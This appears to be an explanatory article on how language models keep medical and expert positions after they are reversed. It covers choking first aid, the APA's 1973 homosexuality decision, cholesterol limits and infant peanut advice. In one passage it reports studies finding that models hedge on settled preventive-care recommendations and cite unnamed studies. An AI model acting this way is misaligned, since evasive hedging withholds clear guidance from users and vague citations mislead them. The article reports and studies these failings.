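# Official positions that were later reversed, and language models that keep the old ones

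## How an official position gets into a language model

Medical associations, health agencies and other expert bodies publish positions on what is true, what counts as an illness and what people should do. They sometimes withdraw or contradict these positions later. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn many of these positions from text that their developers collected up to a certain date, so a model can keep giving advice that the expert body has dropped.

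First aid for choking is a recent case. In 2020 the American Heart Association, which writes resuscitation guidelines for the United States, told rescuers to give a choking adult repeated abdominal thrusts (the Heimlich manoeuvre). On 22 October 2025 it changed this to alternating cycles of five back blows followed by five abdominal thrusts, as described in its *Top Things to Know* (2025). The training data for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, ends in July 2025, before the change, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. In October 2026, a year after the change, Anthropic's *Models overview* still mentioned Haiku 4.5 among the models available to developers. If a developer built a first-aid app on it without web search, the app would answer a question about a choking adult from training data that can contain no adult guideline from the association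 newer than the one from 2020.

The old advice and the new are both authoritative positions, meaning what a recognised expert or official body states as its view or advice at a given date. A reversal occurs when the body withdraws or contradicts its earlier position, not when it only adds detail. The association's *2025 BLS Science Summary Table* (2025), which compares the old and new advice, contains both kinds of change. The instruction to give back blows first contradicts the 2020 text, while the new line about alerting the emergency services only adds to it. If the app sends its user straight to abdominal thrusts and presents this as current advice, it is giving a frozen position, which is one that the body has superseded but the model still gives as current.

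### From training text to an answer

Developers train a model in stages, and pretraining is the first and largest. Software feeds the model a huge body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every point the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software then checks which token did come next and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this token would have been slightly more probable. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training drives down the quantity

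−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

That sum doesn't account for whether a statement is true or when it was written, so a superseded guideline counts as much as its replacement, and more if the web repeats it more often. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge, describes the result as knowledge encoded in the weights. An editor can't look up the choking advice and correct it as they could in a database, because no single entry holds it.

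A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples or ratings, such as sample answers or judgements about which of two answers is better. Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, but it shapes how the model answers and which claims it presents as settled. Vladika and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, overwhelmingly wrote that studies had shown some effect without naming any study. They suspect that it learned to do this from training on ratings.

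The training cutoff is the date after which the developer collected no text for training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026, so both of these models had a chance to learn the new choking advice. One date for a whole model can mislead, though. A model's knowledge of a particular subject may in fact match an earlier date, its effective cutoff. Google concedes as much for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it released in September 2026: 9to5Google (2026) quotes a cutoff of March 2026 "for some domains", with knowledge in others possibly ending in January 2025. The choking guideline came out between those two dates. Whether Gemini 3.8 Flash picked it up in training depends on which side of the line first aid falls, and the quoted sentence leaves that open. (Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, one for training data and one for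 reliable knowledge. For Fable 5.1 they coincide.)

A closed-book answer is one that a model gives from its training alone, without looking anything up. With retrieval, software fetches documents when the user asks a question and places them before the model. The model then predicts its answer from the question and the documents together, and its weights don't change. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests these situations separately. In one condition, the models received only a clinical topic. In another, they also received the earlier recommendation and its year. In a third, they received all of this plus evidence from the updated guideline, with a request to revise the old advice.

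Retrieval helps only if it finds the right document and the model follows it. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, generated 630 patient cases on topics where BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, had recently changed its American advice. Without access to any documents, seven of Google's Gemini models followed the new advice in 70.9 percent of these cases on average. Web search raised that average by 4.6 percentage points, and giving the models the updated text raised it by 15. When given the superseded text, every model scored lower than it had with no documents. Models therefore often follow the document they are given, whether or not it is current, but when a document disagrees with what a model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict, the model may keep to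 its training.

### Why developers and models lean on expert bodies

No developer can have specialists rule on every question a user might ask, but expert bodies have already published dated positions on many of them, and some grade their own confidence. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on screening, counselling and preventive drugs, gives each recommendation a letter. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, collected all 142 recommendations on the panel's website as of May 2025. The panel recommended for or against a service in 76 of them (grades A, B and D), left the choice to doctor and patient in 8 (grade C), and found the evidence insufficient in 58 (grade I).

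A model can use such grades to sort claims. An A or a D supports treating the matter as settled and answering plainly. Where recognised bodies differ, or one of them leaves the choice open, a developer may prefer that the model present several views fairly without endorsing one. A claim that contradicts a firm official position and has no comparable body behind it is likely to be treated as fringe, so the model rejects it or mentions it only with a warning. An "I" is also a position, and a model departs from the panel if it gives firm advice on an "I" or hedges on an A.

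In practice, hedging is the more common fault. Johnson and Gaissmaier asked 35 models questions based on the 142 recommendations. The best model in 2025 agreed with the panel in 67 percent of tests, and the best in 2026 agreed in 88 percent. The disagreements came mainly from answers that avoided a definite statement. When the researchers asked for a letter grade instead of advice, the top scores rose to 86 and 94 percent. Part of the shortfall therefore seems to come from how models answer rather than what they learned, which points to fine-tuning as a cause.

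Developers also put this sorting into written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes the aim of "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. Someone has to decide which viewpoints are significant and which sources are reliable. The positions of expert bodies are the obvious choice, especially since they also matter outside the chatbot. For example, US law makes insurers pay in full for preventive services that the Task Force recommends, as *Socioeconomic and Geographic Differences in Mammography Trends* notes. Some medical products, including OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Healthcare, are also made partly to cite guidelines to their users.

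There is a case against relying this heavily on guidelines. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects how patients fare, points out that publishers update guidelines very infrequently because writing them takes a formal process and many experts. Guidelines also tend to leave out patients who do not fit the usual pattern. In one example from the paper, a patient was caught in a prescribing cascade, where doctors treat one drug's side effects with another drug. OpenEvidence's guideline-based answer was to raise the dose of furosemide, a diuretic, when it should have been to lower it. The objection is fair, but it is a stronger reason not to rely on guidelines alone than to stop consulting them. A developer who dropped them would still need some way to tell settled claims from open ones, and counting web pages would be worse.

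### Three ways a position can be out of date

A model that still puts abdominal thrusts first might do so for any of three reasons, and the repair is different in each case.

The simplest reason a model gives an old official position is that the position changed after the model's training cutoff. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* (Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025) reports a clear example. In May 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, changed its advice on estimating a person's risk of heart disease and stroke, and told doctors to use a particular calculator for people aged 25 to 84. GPT-4, with a cutoff of April 2023, consistently gave the range as 40 to 84. GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023, gave the new range. Those two models differ in more than their cutoffs,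 so testing GPT-4 with and without the guideline gives better evidence. It answered none of the ten questions on this point correctly without the guideline, and all ten correctly when it could consult it.

But a correct answer does not prove that the model learned of the change. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) gives the example of a 2025 recommendation on pregnancy after weight-loss surgery, which resembled a 2019 consensus paper that a model could have learned. Something similar could happen with choking, since the American Heart Association's 2020 advice for infants already began with back slaps.

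A model may also repeat an old position that changed well before its training cutoff, because older text outweighs newer text. Vladika and colleagues collected 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, had changed its verdict. One asks whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers called for better studies, and by 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little. Most of the newest verdicts predate 2023, when, according to the researchers, the models' training data ended, yet the eight models they tested gave the superseded verdict in 32 to 41 percent of their answers. This is weak evidence, because random guessing among the three possible verdicts would give the superseded one a third of the time. The better evidence is that the models' explanations often referred to reviews many years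 old, and that older reviews, which have had longer to spread, turned up more often than recent ones in the one training collection the researchers could search.

A model trained on old text also learns the arguments for the old position. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the case of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. In 2024 the European Association of Urology recommended considering it for some patients with advanced urothelial cancer, which mostly affects the bladder. It removed the recommendation in 2025, after the drug's American approval for that use was withdrawn. A model can still defend the drug with real citations to evidence that was valid under the earlier standard.

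The old position may also be in the fine-tuning examples or the written rules. For example, a developer's 2024 rating guide might have required raters to mark down any advice for a choking adult that did not start with abdominal thrusts. If the developer then pretrained a new model on text from 2026 but reused the old ratings, it could teach the model the superseded order again. Outdated test questions can have the same effect. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that cases experts write by hand are costly to update as clinical standards change, and a developer who grades against an old answer key will mark the new advice wrong.

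Companies also have to revise the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company's models had come to follow the document more closely, and says that changes to the policies may explain some of the improvement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking that decides whose instructions apply when those of OpenAI, the developers who build on its models and the users conflict. An outdated instruction can come from any of the three. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because companies publish few of their fine-tuning examples.

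### Three kinds of reversal

Bodies reverse themselves for different reasons, and the reason bears on what a model ought to tell a user about the old position.

Sometimes new evidence changes the answer to a factual question. For the choking advice, the American Heart Association's *Part 7* (2025) cites a study of 709 people in which back blows were associated with better relief of the blockage and fewer injuries than abdominal thrusts, though nobody has run a randomised trial. In this case, a model can answer that the old advice now looks worse than the new.

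In other cases the body changes a definition or a value judgement. *Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models* recounts that the European Society of Cardiology revised its blood pressure categories in 2024. Such a revision can move a patient from one category to another even though their reading is the same. American psychiatry's 1973 decision on homosexuality depended largely on what should count as a disorder. More measurement would not have settled that question, so a model misdescribes the change if it calls the old position a factual error, like a wrong dose.

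A body may also change its policy because conditions have changed, as health agencies did with masks in 2020. Similarly, the US Preventive Services Task Force raised the starting age for routine mammograms from 40 to 50 in 2009 and returned it to 40 in 2024, citing rising incidence among women in their forties and racial disparities, according to *Media Reporting of the 2024 US Preventive Services Task Force Mammography Guideline*. Such advice may have been right for its time, but a model that has learned the recommendation without the conditions behind it cannot determine whether it still applies.

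Real reversals mix these kinds. Rising incidence is new evidence, and even the choking change was based on more than the study, because the association chose alternating sets of five partly to match its existing advice for infants and children.

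## The 1973 decision that homosexuality is not a mental disorder

The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders in December 1973. New findings, a new definition of mental disorder and outside pressure all contributed. Bayer (1987), in *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry*, reconstructed the episode from interviews and the participants' files. The vote took an afternoon, but the change began years earlier and wasn't complete until 1987, or until 2019 at the World Health Organization.

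### The old position and the evidence against it

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the standard list of psychiatric diagnoses in the United States. The first edition (1952) classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second (1968) classed it as a "sexual deviation" (Drescher, 2015, *Out of DSM*). The 1968 entry had a code number, 302.0, but no definition.

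Psychoanalysts dominated American psychiatry at the time. Unlike Freud, they considered homosexuality an illness, and most of them blamed it on faulty parenting. Two of them, Irving Bieber and Charles Socarides, reported cures that, according to Drescher, nobody ever meaningfully verified. The evidence was also skewed, because the gay people clinicians met and wrote about were patients.

Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist at the University of California in Los Angeles, studied gay men who were neither patients nor prisoners. She found 30 through the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation, and matched each with a heterosexual man of similar age, education and IQ (Hooker, 1957, *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual*). She excluded anyone in therapy and dropped five men from each group who seemed considerably disturbed at screening. The remaining 60 men took the Rorschach inkblot test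 and two tests in which people make up stories about pictures. Two Rorschach experts received the inkblot records in random order, labelled only with the men's ages, and rated each man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted).

One Rorschach expert rated 22 of the 30 gay men and 23 of the 30 heterosexual men average or better. The other gave that rating to 22 gay men and 19 heterosexual men. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a third expert, who rated the stories, found no significant difference either. Hooker then gave the Rorschach experts the records in matched pairs and asked them to identify the gay man in each pair. They got 17 and 18 of the 30 pairs right, compared with an average of 15 for random guessing.

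The study has weaknesses, and Hooker named most of them. The two Rorschach experts gave the same rating to only 19 of the 60 men. The sample was not random, and since she had screened out disturbed men, it can't show how common disturbance was among gay men in general. But she was testing a universal claim. In 1955 a prominent psychiatric group had described persistent homosexual behaviour in an adult as a symptom of severe emotional disorder, and to refute that, Hooker wrote, "All we need is a single case in which the answer is negative." Her argument holds only if a disorder would show up somewhere outside a man's sex life. She admitted that someone could still hold that the pathology was confined to the sexual sector, and the 1973 dispute was mainly about whether that view was right.

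Other research supported the same conclusion. Alfred Kinsey's surveys found that 37 percent of males had had some homosexual experience, and the anthropologist Clellan Ford and the psychologist Frank Beach showed that neither homosexual behaviour nor tolerance of it was rare across cultures. According to Drescher, psychiatrists mostly ignored this research. The association printed its "sexual deviation" entry eleven years after Hooker's paper.

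### From protest to proposal

In May 1970 gay activists and feminists disrupted the association's annual meeting in San Francisco, where a psychiatrist was presenting a paper on aversive conditioning, a treatment that pairs homosexual stimuli with something unpleasant. Kent Robinson, a psychiatrist who sympathised with the protesters, then warned the programme chair that they might break up the entire next meeting unless they got their own panel. The chair agreed to the panel, and the activists held it at the 1971 meeting in Washington. They also stormed a formal convocation there, where the activist Frank Kameny seized a microphone and declared war on psychiatry.

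The 1972 meeting in Dallas was calmer. The activists had a booth, and their panel included a psychiatrist who appeared as "Dr. Anonymous". This was John Fryer, who wore a rubber mask, an enormous wig and an oversized tuxedo, and spoke through a microphone that distorted his voice (Lenzer, 2003, *John Fryer*). "I am a homosexual. I am a psychiatrist," he began. He told the audience that more than two hundred gay psychiatrists were attending the convention, and that they hid their homosexuality because exposure would end their careers. The official position had therefore kept some of the evidence against it hidden, since psychiatrists who believed that gay people could not function well had been working beside gay colleagues without knowing it.

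That October, activists disrupted a conference of behaviour therapists. Robert Spitzer, a New York psychiatrist on the association's Committee on Nomenclature, which was responsible for the manual, talked to them and promised them a hearing. On 8 February 1973 the psychologist Charles Silverstein put their case to the committee, citing Hooker, Kinsey and later studies. He also listed ways the diagnosis harmed people. New York's taxi commission, for instance, had demanded that a gay driver see a psychiatrist twice a year to prove he was fit to drive. None of the committee members was an expert on homosexuality, and Bayer reports that much of the research was new to them.

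Spitzer did not favour deletion at first, and he turned down a colleague's draft because it supported deletion. By May he was close to changing his mind. That month, a debate on the question drew almost a thousand people at the annual meeting in Honolulu. During the meeting, the activist Ronald Gold took Spitzer, uninvited, to a private gathering of gay psychiatrists, some of whom were furious at being exposed to an outsider. Spitzer wrote his proposal within a month.

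### Spitzer's definition

The American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973) reprints Spitzer's proposal. He began with facts he thought hardly anyone would dispute. Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation, functioned well and showed no sign of mental illness, unless one counted homosexuality itself as an illness. Others were unhappy with their orientation, and psychiatrists disagreed about why.

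He then proposed that a condition is a psychiatric disorder only if it regularly causes distress or regularly goes with general impairment in social functioning. The word "regularly" mattered because some gay people were distressed, but so many were not that homosexuality by itself did not meet this definition. Spitzer offered a new diagnosis, "sexual orientation disturbance", for those who were distressed or wanted to change.

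Spitzer rejected the argument that heterosexuality is the best way for people to function and that falling short of it is a disorder. By that standard, he argued, the manual would also have to list celibacy, vegetarianism, religious fanaticism and racism. But he did not endorse homosexuality. He wrote that gay activists would say psychiatry had recognised it as being as "normal" as heterosexuality, and that they "will be wrong."

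That reticence won votes. Louis Jolyon West, who argued hard for the proposal on one of the association's councils, believed that homosexuality usually reflected a disturbance in development. Spitzer's definition allowed him to hold that belief and still vote to delete the diagnosis.

### The votes of 1973 and 1974

Spitzer's committee never formally approved the proposal. Its chair, Henry Brill, reported that the members were "completely divided", with only one or two in favour of quick approval. (Drescher writes that the committee agreed, but Bayer's account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and cites Brill's letter.) The proposal went instead to the association's research council, which backed it unanimously, then to the assembly of local branches and another committee, and on 15 December 1973 to the board of trustees.

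Bieber, Socarides and a third opponent spoke to the board before it voted. On the first ballot, nine trustees supported the new category, four opposed it and two abstained. One trustee then suggested saying that homosexuality by itself does not "necessarily" constitute a psychiatric disorder. This satisfied members who did not want to declare the matter closed, and the final vote was thirteen to none, with two abstentions. The APA Foundation's *Psychiatric News, Vol. IX, No. 1, January 1974* quotes the ruling with "necessarily" in it, but the association left the word out when it reprinted the manual, so one official text of the decision is more qualified than the other.

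Socarides and his allies quickly gathered more than two hundred signatures and forced a referendum on whether to uphold the trustees' decision. *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals* (Schmeck, 1974) reported on 9 April that 5,854 members had voted for the trustees (58 percent of ballots), 3,810 had voted against (38 percent) and 367 had abstained. Socarides later put the turnout at 25 percent, and *The removal of pluto from the class of planets* (Zachar and Kendler, 2012) repeats that figure, but 10,031 ballots from roughly 20,000 members is a turnout of about 50 percent.

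Leading members of the association signed a letter urging colleagues to uphold the trustees' decision. The National Gay Task Force helped draft the letter and paid to mail it, but the letter did not mention the group's involvement. An internal inquiry called the omission unwise but found no unethical conduct, and it rejected Socarides's claim that disclosure would have reversed the result. It also said that neither the trustees nor the members should decide scientific questions by vote.

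### A partial change, and a slow one

The reprinted manual contradicted itself on a single page. Code 302.0 now had the new diagnosis, with a statement that homosexuality is not by itself a disorder. Just above it, the general description of sexual deviations still covered people whose interests were directed "primarily toward objects other than people of the opposite sex". According to a footnote acknowledging the inconsistency, nobody had made specific recommendations for changing the description.

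Gold had objected to the replacement diagnosis before the trustees saw it. He pointed out that it applied only to gay people, though heterosexuals could also be unhappy with their orientation, and that it let psychiatrists keep trying to change people whose distress came from other people's bigotry. In 1980, the American Psychiatric Association replaced that diagnosis with "ego-dystonic homosexuality" in the third edition of its manual, *DSM-III Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which reserves the term for people who want to become more heterosexual and whose homosexual arousal is a persistent source of distress. Critics asked whether short people unhappy about their height were mentally ill too. The association dropped the diagnosis in 1987, but a catch-all category in the manual still mentioned distress about one's sexual orientation until 2013.

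Other health authorities changed their positions later. Sweden's health board stopped classing homosexuality as an illness in 1979. The World Health Organization removed it from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list most countries use, in 1990, but kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their orientation until it adopted a new edition in 2019. The Chinese Society of Psychiatry removed homosexuality from its own manual in 2001 but also kept a diagnosis for people in distress.

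In his proposal, Spitzer also wrote that modern treatment enabled a significant proportion of gay people who wished to change their orientation to do so, a claim that has not held up. Decades later he published a study suggesting that such therapy could work, and in 2012 he apologised for it, as Psychiatric News' *Spitzer Issues Apology for Study Supporting Reparative Therapy* reports. Anyone who copies the whole 1973 document as the corrected view will repeat its claim about treatment.

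### Evidence or politics

In Time's *An Instant Cure*, Socarides called the ruling "the medical hoax of the century". He believed the association had given in to a pressure group and shut out the people with the most clinical experience of homosexuality. He told the trustees that one could support gay people's civil rights and still think them ill. That distinction is sound up to a point, since a diagnosis does not justify sacking anyone.

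Opponents of the decision also objected to Spitzer's definition of a disorder. They argued that distress was a poor test, because a patient's lack of distress might show how deep the disorder went. That can happen, as when a person in a manic episode feels wonderful. But mania wrecks people's work and relationships, so it meets the other half of Spitzer's test, impaired functioning. Hooker's men were holding down jobs. If contentment and good functioning both count as symptoms, no gay man could ever be evidence against the diagnosis. The opponents' stronger objection was that the definition might also remove other sexual deviations from the list of disorders. Spitzer had conceded this for mild voyeurism.

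The complaint about experts is harder to judge. It is true that nobody on the committee specialised in homosexuality. Zachar and Kendler observe, however, that many of the specialists had an interest in keeping the diagnosis their work was built on. They also doubt that voting was what upset people, in psychiatry or in astronomy, where Pluto lost its status as a planet by a vote in 2006. The losers in both fields minded that the wrong group had been given the authority to decide. Socarides's allies, after all, condemned the trustees for settling science by ballot and then demanded a larger ballot. (Bieber's defence was that the trustees had started it.)

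Bayer writes that "The status of homosexuality is a political question", because no scientific method could show whether it is a disease given in nature. In his view, calling it a disease, or declining to, means choosing what sexuality is for. Unlike the critics, he does not conclude that politics defeated science, although he describes the pressure in detail and notes that Spitzer worked out his definition after deciding that homosexuality did not belong in the manual.

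Spitzer answered in 1973 that the profession had only to define a disorder, and did not have to agree on the causes or the value of homosexuality. He later moved closer to Bayer's position. In *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III*, published in 1981, he called the 1973 change a compromise and argued that the underlying issue was a value judgement about heterosexuality.

The protests explain the timing of the decision better than the research does. Hooker's results had been in print for sixteen years, and the committee looked at them only after activists had forced their way in. The protests explain the outcome less well. Bayer reports that some trustees privately thought homosexuality was a disorder even by Spitzer's definition, but acknowledged that they lacked the evidence to show it. Without studies of people who were not patients, Spitzer could not have said that so many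 gay people functioned well, and his definition would have kept the diagnosis in the manual.

### One rule at three dates

Suppose someone answering questions about homosexuality had to treat as fringe any view that the leading professional body rejects. In the United States, that body is the American Psychiatric Association. British psychiatrists had no diagnostic manual of their own and used the ICD, which the World Health Organization publishes. This example therefore treats the WHO as the authority in Britain, although it is not a professional body.

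| Date | Fringe in the United States | Fringe in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Homosexuality is not a disorder | Homosexuality is not a disorder |
| 1974 | Homosexuality is in itself a disorder | Homosexuality is not a disorder |
| End of 1990 | Homosexuality is in itself a disorder | Homosexuality is in itself a disorder |

In 1970 the rule would have excluded Hooker's conclusion in both countries. It would also have excluded Judd Marmor, a psychoanalyst who had criticised the orthodox view in print since 1965 and whom the association's members elected as their next president in 1974. The respectable answer in 1970 was the one Lionel Ovesey, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, gave *The New York Times*: "Homosexuality is a psychiatric or emotional illness" (quoted in Hond, 2026, *A Shrink Walks into a Gay Tiki Bar…*). A model trained only on text from that period would have learned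 the same answer.

By the summer of 1974 the official American position had reversed, and the rule would have classed Socarides as fringe, along with the 3,810 psychiatrists who had voted his way a few months earlier. They made up 38 percent of the voters, a large share to call fringe. The rule would also have excluded Gold's objections to "sexual orientation disturbance", which the American Psychiatric Association replaced in 1980 with another diagnosis that it dropped in 1987. In Britain, where the ICD still listed homosexuality, a strict reading of the rule would have made the association itself a fringe source.

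In May 1990 the World Health Organization approved a new list that no longer included homosexuality, which brought the two countries' official positions into agreement. British hospitals kept using the old list until the middle of the decade, so someone applying the rule in London would have had to choose between the newest official list and the one in daily use. The Chinese manual listed homosexuality as a disorder until 2001.

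A journal that had published a 1974 study on changing a young boy's "deviant" sex-role behaviour later defended the study partly by saying that the association and its manual still regarded homosexuality as pathological at the time. *The weight of harm*, a response to the journal, points out that the association had already removed the diagnosis in 1973. Even when deference is used only to defend past conduct, someone has to check what the body held that year.

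The rule has some merit. In three of the table's six cells, it gives the answer to the main question that psychiatry now accepts, and someone who ignored expert bodies would have had no protection from quack cures at any of the three dates. People could also have detected the rule's failure in 1970 at the time, because the manual's entry had no definition, the case for it was based on patients, and a published comparison with blind ratings contradicted it. A less rigid rule would require the answer to give the body's position with its date and grounds, followed by the best published evidence against it. In 1970 that answer would have included Hooker's evidence. However, in 1990 it might still have included Socarides's, unless the rule also required checking whether his evidence had improved since 1973.

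## Dietary advice that was reversed, and how often medical advice is

Dietary advice rarely reverses as completely as American psychiatry did in 1973. An agency may withdraw a numerical limit but keep the warning behind it, as happened with the American limit on cholesterol in food, which lasted from 1968 to 2015. Or it may change its advice for only one group of people. American paediatricians advised keeping peanuts from infants in 2000 and withdrew that advice in 2008, which came closer to a full reversal, but only for some children.

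### Eggs and cholesterol

The body makes cholesterol, and people also get it from food, mainly meat, eggs and dairy products. High levels of cholesterol in the blood, especially LDL cholesterol, raise the risk of heart disease. The dispute is about whether eating cholesterol raises blood levels enough to matter.

In 1968 the American Heart Association advised everyone to eat less than 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day and no more than three egg yolks a week. *The Fifty Year Rehabilitation of the Egg* (McNamara, 2015) describes three kinds of evidence behind this advice. Animals that ate cholesterol developed diseased arteries, populations that ate more of it had more heart disease, and volunteers who ate a lot of it had more cholesterol in their blood.

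All three kinds of evidence had problems. Many of the animals were rabbits, which are herbivores, and *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines* notes that researchers had fed them extreme amounts of cholesterol. The populations that ate more cholesterol also ate more saturated fat, because the same foods contain both, and the simple correlations of the time couldn't separate their effects. Some volunteers ate six eggs a day for six weeks. McNamara had a stake in the matter because he ran the egg industry's research and education centre from 1995, but the American Heart Association's reviewers later raised the same problem about separating the effects of cholesterol from those of the rest of the diet.

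A formula that the physiologist Ancel Keys published in 1965 gives an idea of the size of the effect:

ΔChol = 1.2(2ΔS − ΔP) + 1.5ΔZ

Here ΔChol is the change in blood cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre. S and P are the percentages of calories from saturated and polyunsaturated fat, and Z is the square root of the cholesterol eaten, in milligrams per 1,000 calories. If a person on 2,000 calories a day halves the cholesterol they eat from 600 to 300 milligrams, Z falls from 17.3 to 12.2, and the formula predicts a drop in blood cholesterol of about 8 milligrams per decilitre. Typical blood levels at the time were above 200. Cutting saturated fat by a little over three percent of calories would have the same predicted effect. So even on the science of the 1960s, the expected benefit of the cholesterol limit was modest.

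McNamara found no reason for choosing 300 milligrams except that it was half of what Americans were thought to eat. A Senate committee adopted it as a national goal in 1977, according to HHS's *History of the Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. By 1995 the American Heart Association, the government's cholesterol programme, the federal dietary guidelines and food labels all used the same figure.

The limits were then lifted one at a time. In 1999 a study of more than 117,000 people found no difference in heart risk between those who ate one egg a week and those who ate one a day. The American Heart Association dropped its egg limit in 2002 but kept the 300-milligram cholesterol limit, which allows one large egg a day but not two. In 2013 the association and the American College of Cardiology found "insufficient evidence" to determine whether eating less cholesterol lowers LDL cholesterol.

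The federal position changed next. The US health and agriculture departments issue the Dietary Guidelines for Americans every five years, after a panel of outside scientists reviews the evidence. The 2015 panel declined to repeat the 300-milligram limit, writing that the evidence "shows no appreciable relationship" between cholesterol in food and in blood (Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee, 2015). The panel called this consistent with the 2013 conclusion, but that overstated the agreement, because the 2013 conclusion was that there was too little evidence to judge whether there was an effect.

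The committee added that cholesterol was "not a nutrient of concern for overconsumption", a technical phrase about how much people eat. *Dietary Cholesterol and Cardiovascular Risk* (Carson, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 2019) explains that cholesterol did not meet the criterion because average intake was already below 300 milligrams. Many readers took the phrase to mean that cholesterol was harmless. Scientific American's *Don't Stop Worrying About Cholesterol* objected that the committee had not meant that. According to ACP Internist's *Guidelines diminish cholesterol worries* (2015), the brief paragraph on cholesterol overshadowed the main conclusions of a report of more than 500 pages.

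The committee only advises, and the two departments did not adopt its wording. Their *2015-2020 Dietary Guidelines for Americans* left out the limit but warned that cholesterol still mattered, and told people to eat "as little dietary cholesterol as possible" within a healthy diet. Read literally, that is stricter than the old limit of 300 milligrams. McNamara's article, published in October 2015 before the guidelines came out, said the old recommendation had "simply been discarded". Anyone who learned the new position from articles published that year would have learned one that the government never adopted.

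Some researchers thought the committee had gone too far. *The 2015 Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee Report Concerning Dietary Cholesterol* (2015) argued that the committee's statement was too general for people with diabetes and for "hyper-responders", whose blood cholesterol reacts strongly to food. The American Heart Association's 2019 review, by Carson and colleagues, reached a conclusion between these two positions. Twelve of the 17 long-term studies it covered found no significant link between dietary cholesterol and heart disease or stroke, but most of the pooled analyses of feeding trials found that eating more cholesterol than the current average raised blood cholesterol. Alice Lichtenstein was vice chair of both the 2015 committee and the review.

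Carson and colleagues recommended healthy overall diets, which tend to be low in cholesterol, instead of a numerical limit. The National Lipid Association still set a limit of 200 milligrams a day for people who already have high blood cholesterol. In 2020 the next federal committee proposed keeping the advice to eat "as little dietary cholesterol as possible". The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which campaigns for plant-based diets, welcomed the proposal.

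### Peanuts for infants

In 1998 the UK Department of Health, worried by a rise in peanut allergy, advised parents with a family history of allergies to keep peanuts from their children until the age of three. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main association of children's doctors in the United States, gave similar advice in 2000 for infants at high risk. No trial had tested whether it worked. The Academy withdrew its advice in 2008 and the British followed in 2009, because they had no good evidence that avoidance prevented allergies. (*Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* runs the two together and dates both to 1998 and 2009.)

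After the advice was withdrawn, the official American position until 2015 was only that delay had no proven benefit, not that parents should do the opposite.

A comparison of Jewish children in Britain and Israel suggested that delaying peanuts might do harm. Peanut allergy was ten times as common in the British children, although the two populations have similar genetic backgrounds, according to *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention*. Israeli parents often gave their infants Bamba, a puffed corn snack made with peanut butter, while British parents typically avoided peanuts, as *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* recounts. The two countries differ in other ways too, so researchers in London ran a randomised trial, Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP).

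The researchers recruited infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. Each infant first had a skin-prick test, in which a nurse pricks a little peanut extract into the skin and measures the swelling. The researchers excluded 76 infants with large swellings, who were probably already allergic. They randomly assigned the other 640 either to avoid peanuts until age five or to eat about 6 grams of peanut protein a week, spread over at least three meals. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* puts the weekly amount at roughly three teaspoons of peanut butter.

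At age five, 17.2 percent of the children assigned to avoid peanuts were allergic to them, compared with 3.2 percent of those assigned to eat them. That is about one case prevented for every seven infants assigned to eat peanuts. *Prevention of Food Allergy* reports that among infants with no swelling on a skin test at the start, the rates were 13.7 percent for avoidance and 1.9 percent for eating peanuts. Among those with a small swelling, they were 35.3 and 10.6 percent. Eating peanuts therefore lowered the allergy rate by more percentage points in the infants for whom avoidance might have looked most prudent.

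Parents knew which group their child was in, but doctors confirmed the allergies with supervised feeding tests, so parents' expectations are unlikely to explain such a large gap. In a follow-up, the children who had eaten peanuts stopped for a year, and most stayed free of the allergy.

LEAP covered only high-risk infants. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* describes a second trial, Enquiring About Tolerance, which introduced six allergenic foods to 1,303 breastfed infants from the general population at either three or six months. Food allergy was somewhat rarer in the early group, at 5.6 percent compared with 7.1 percent, but chance could explain the difference. Fewer than half of the families in the early group kept to the diet.

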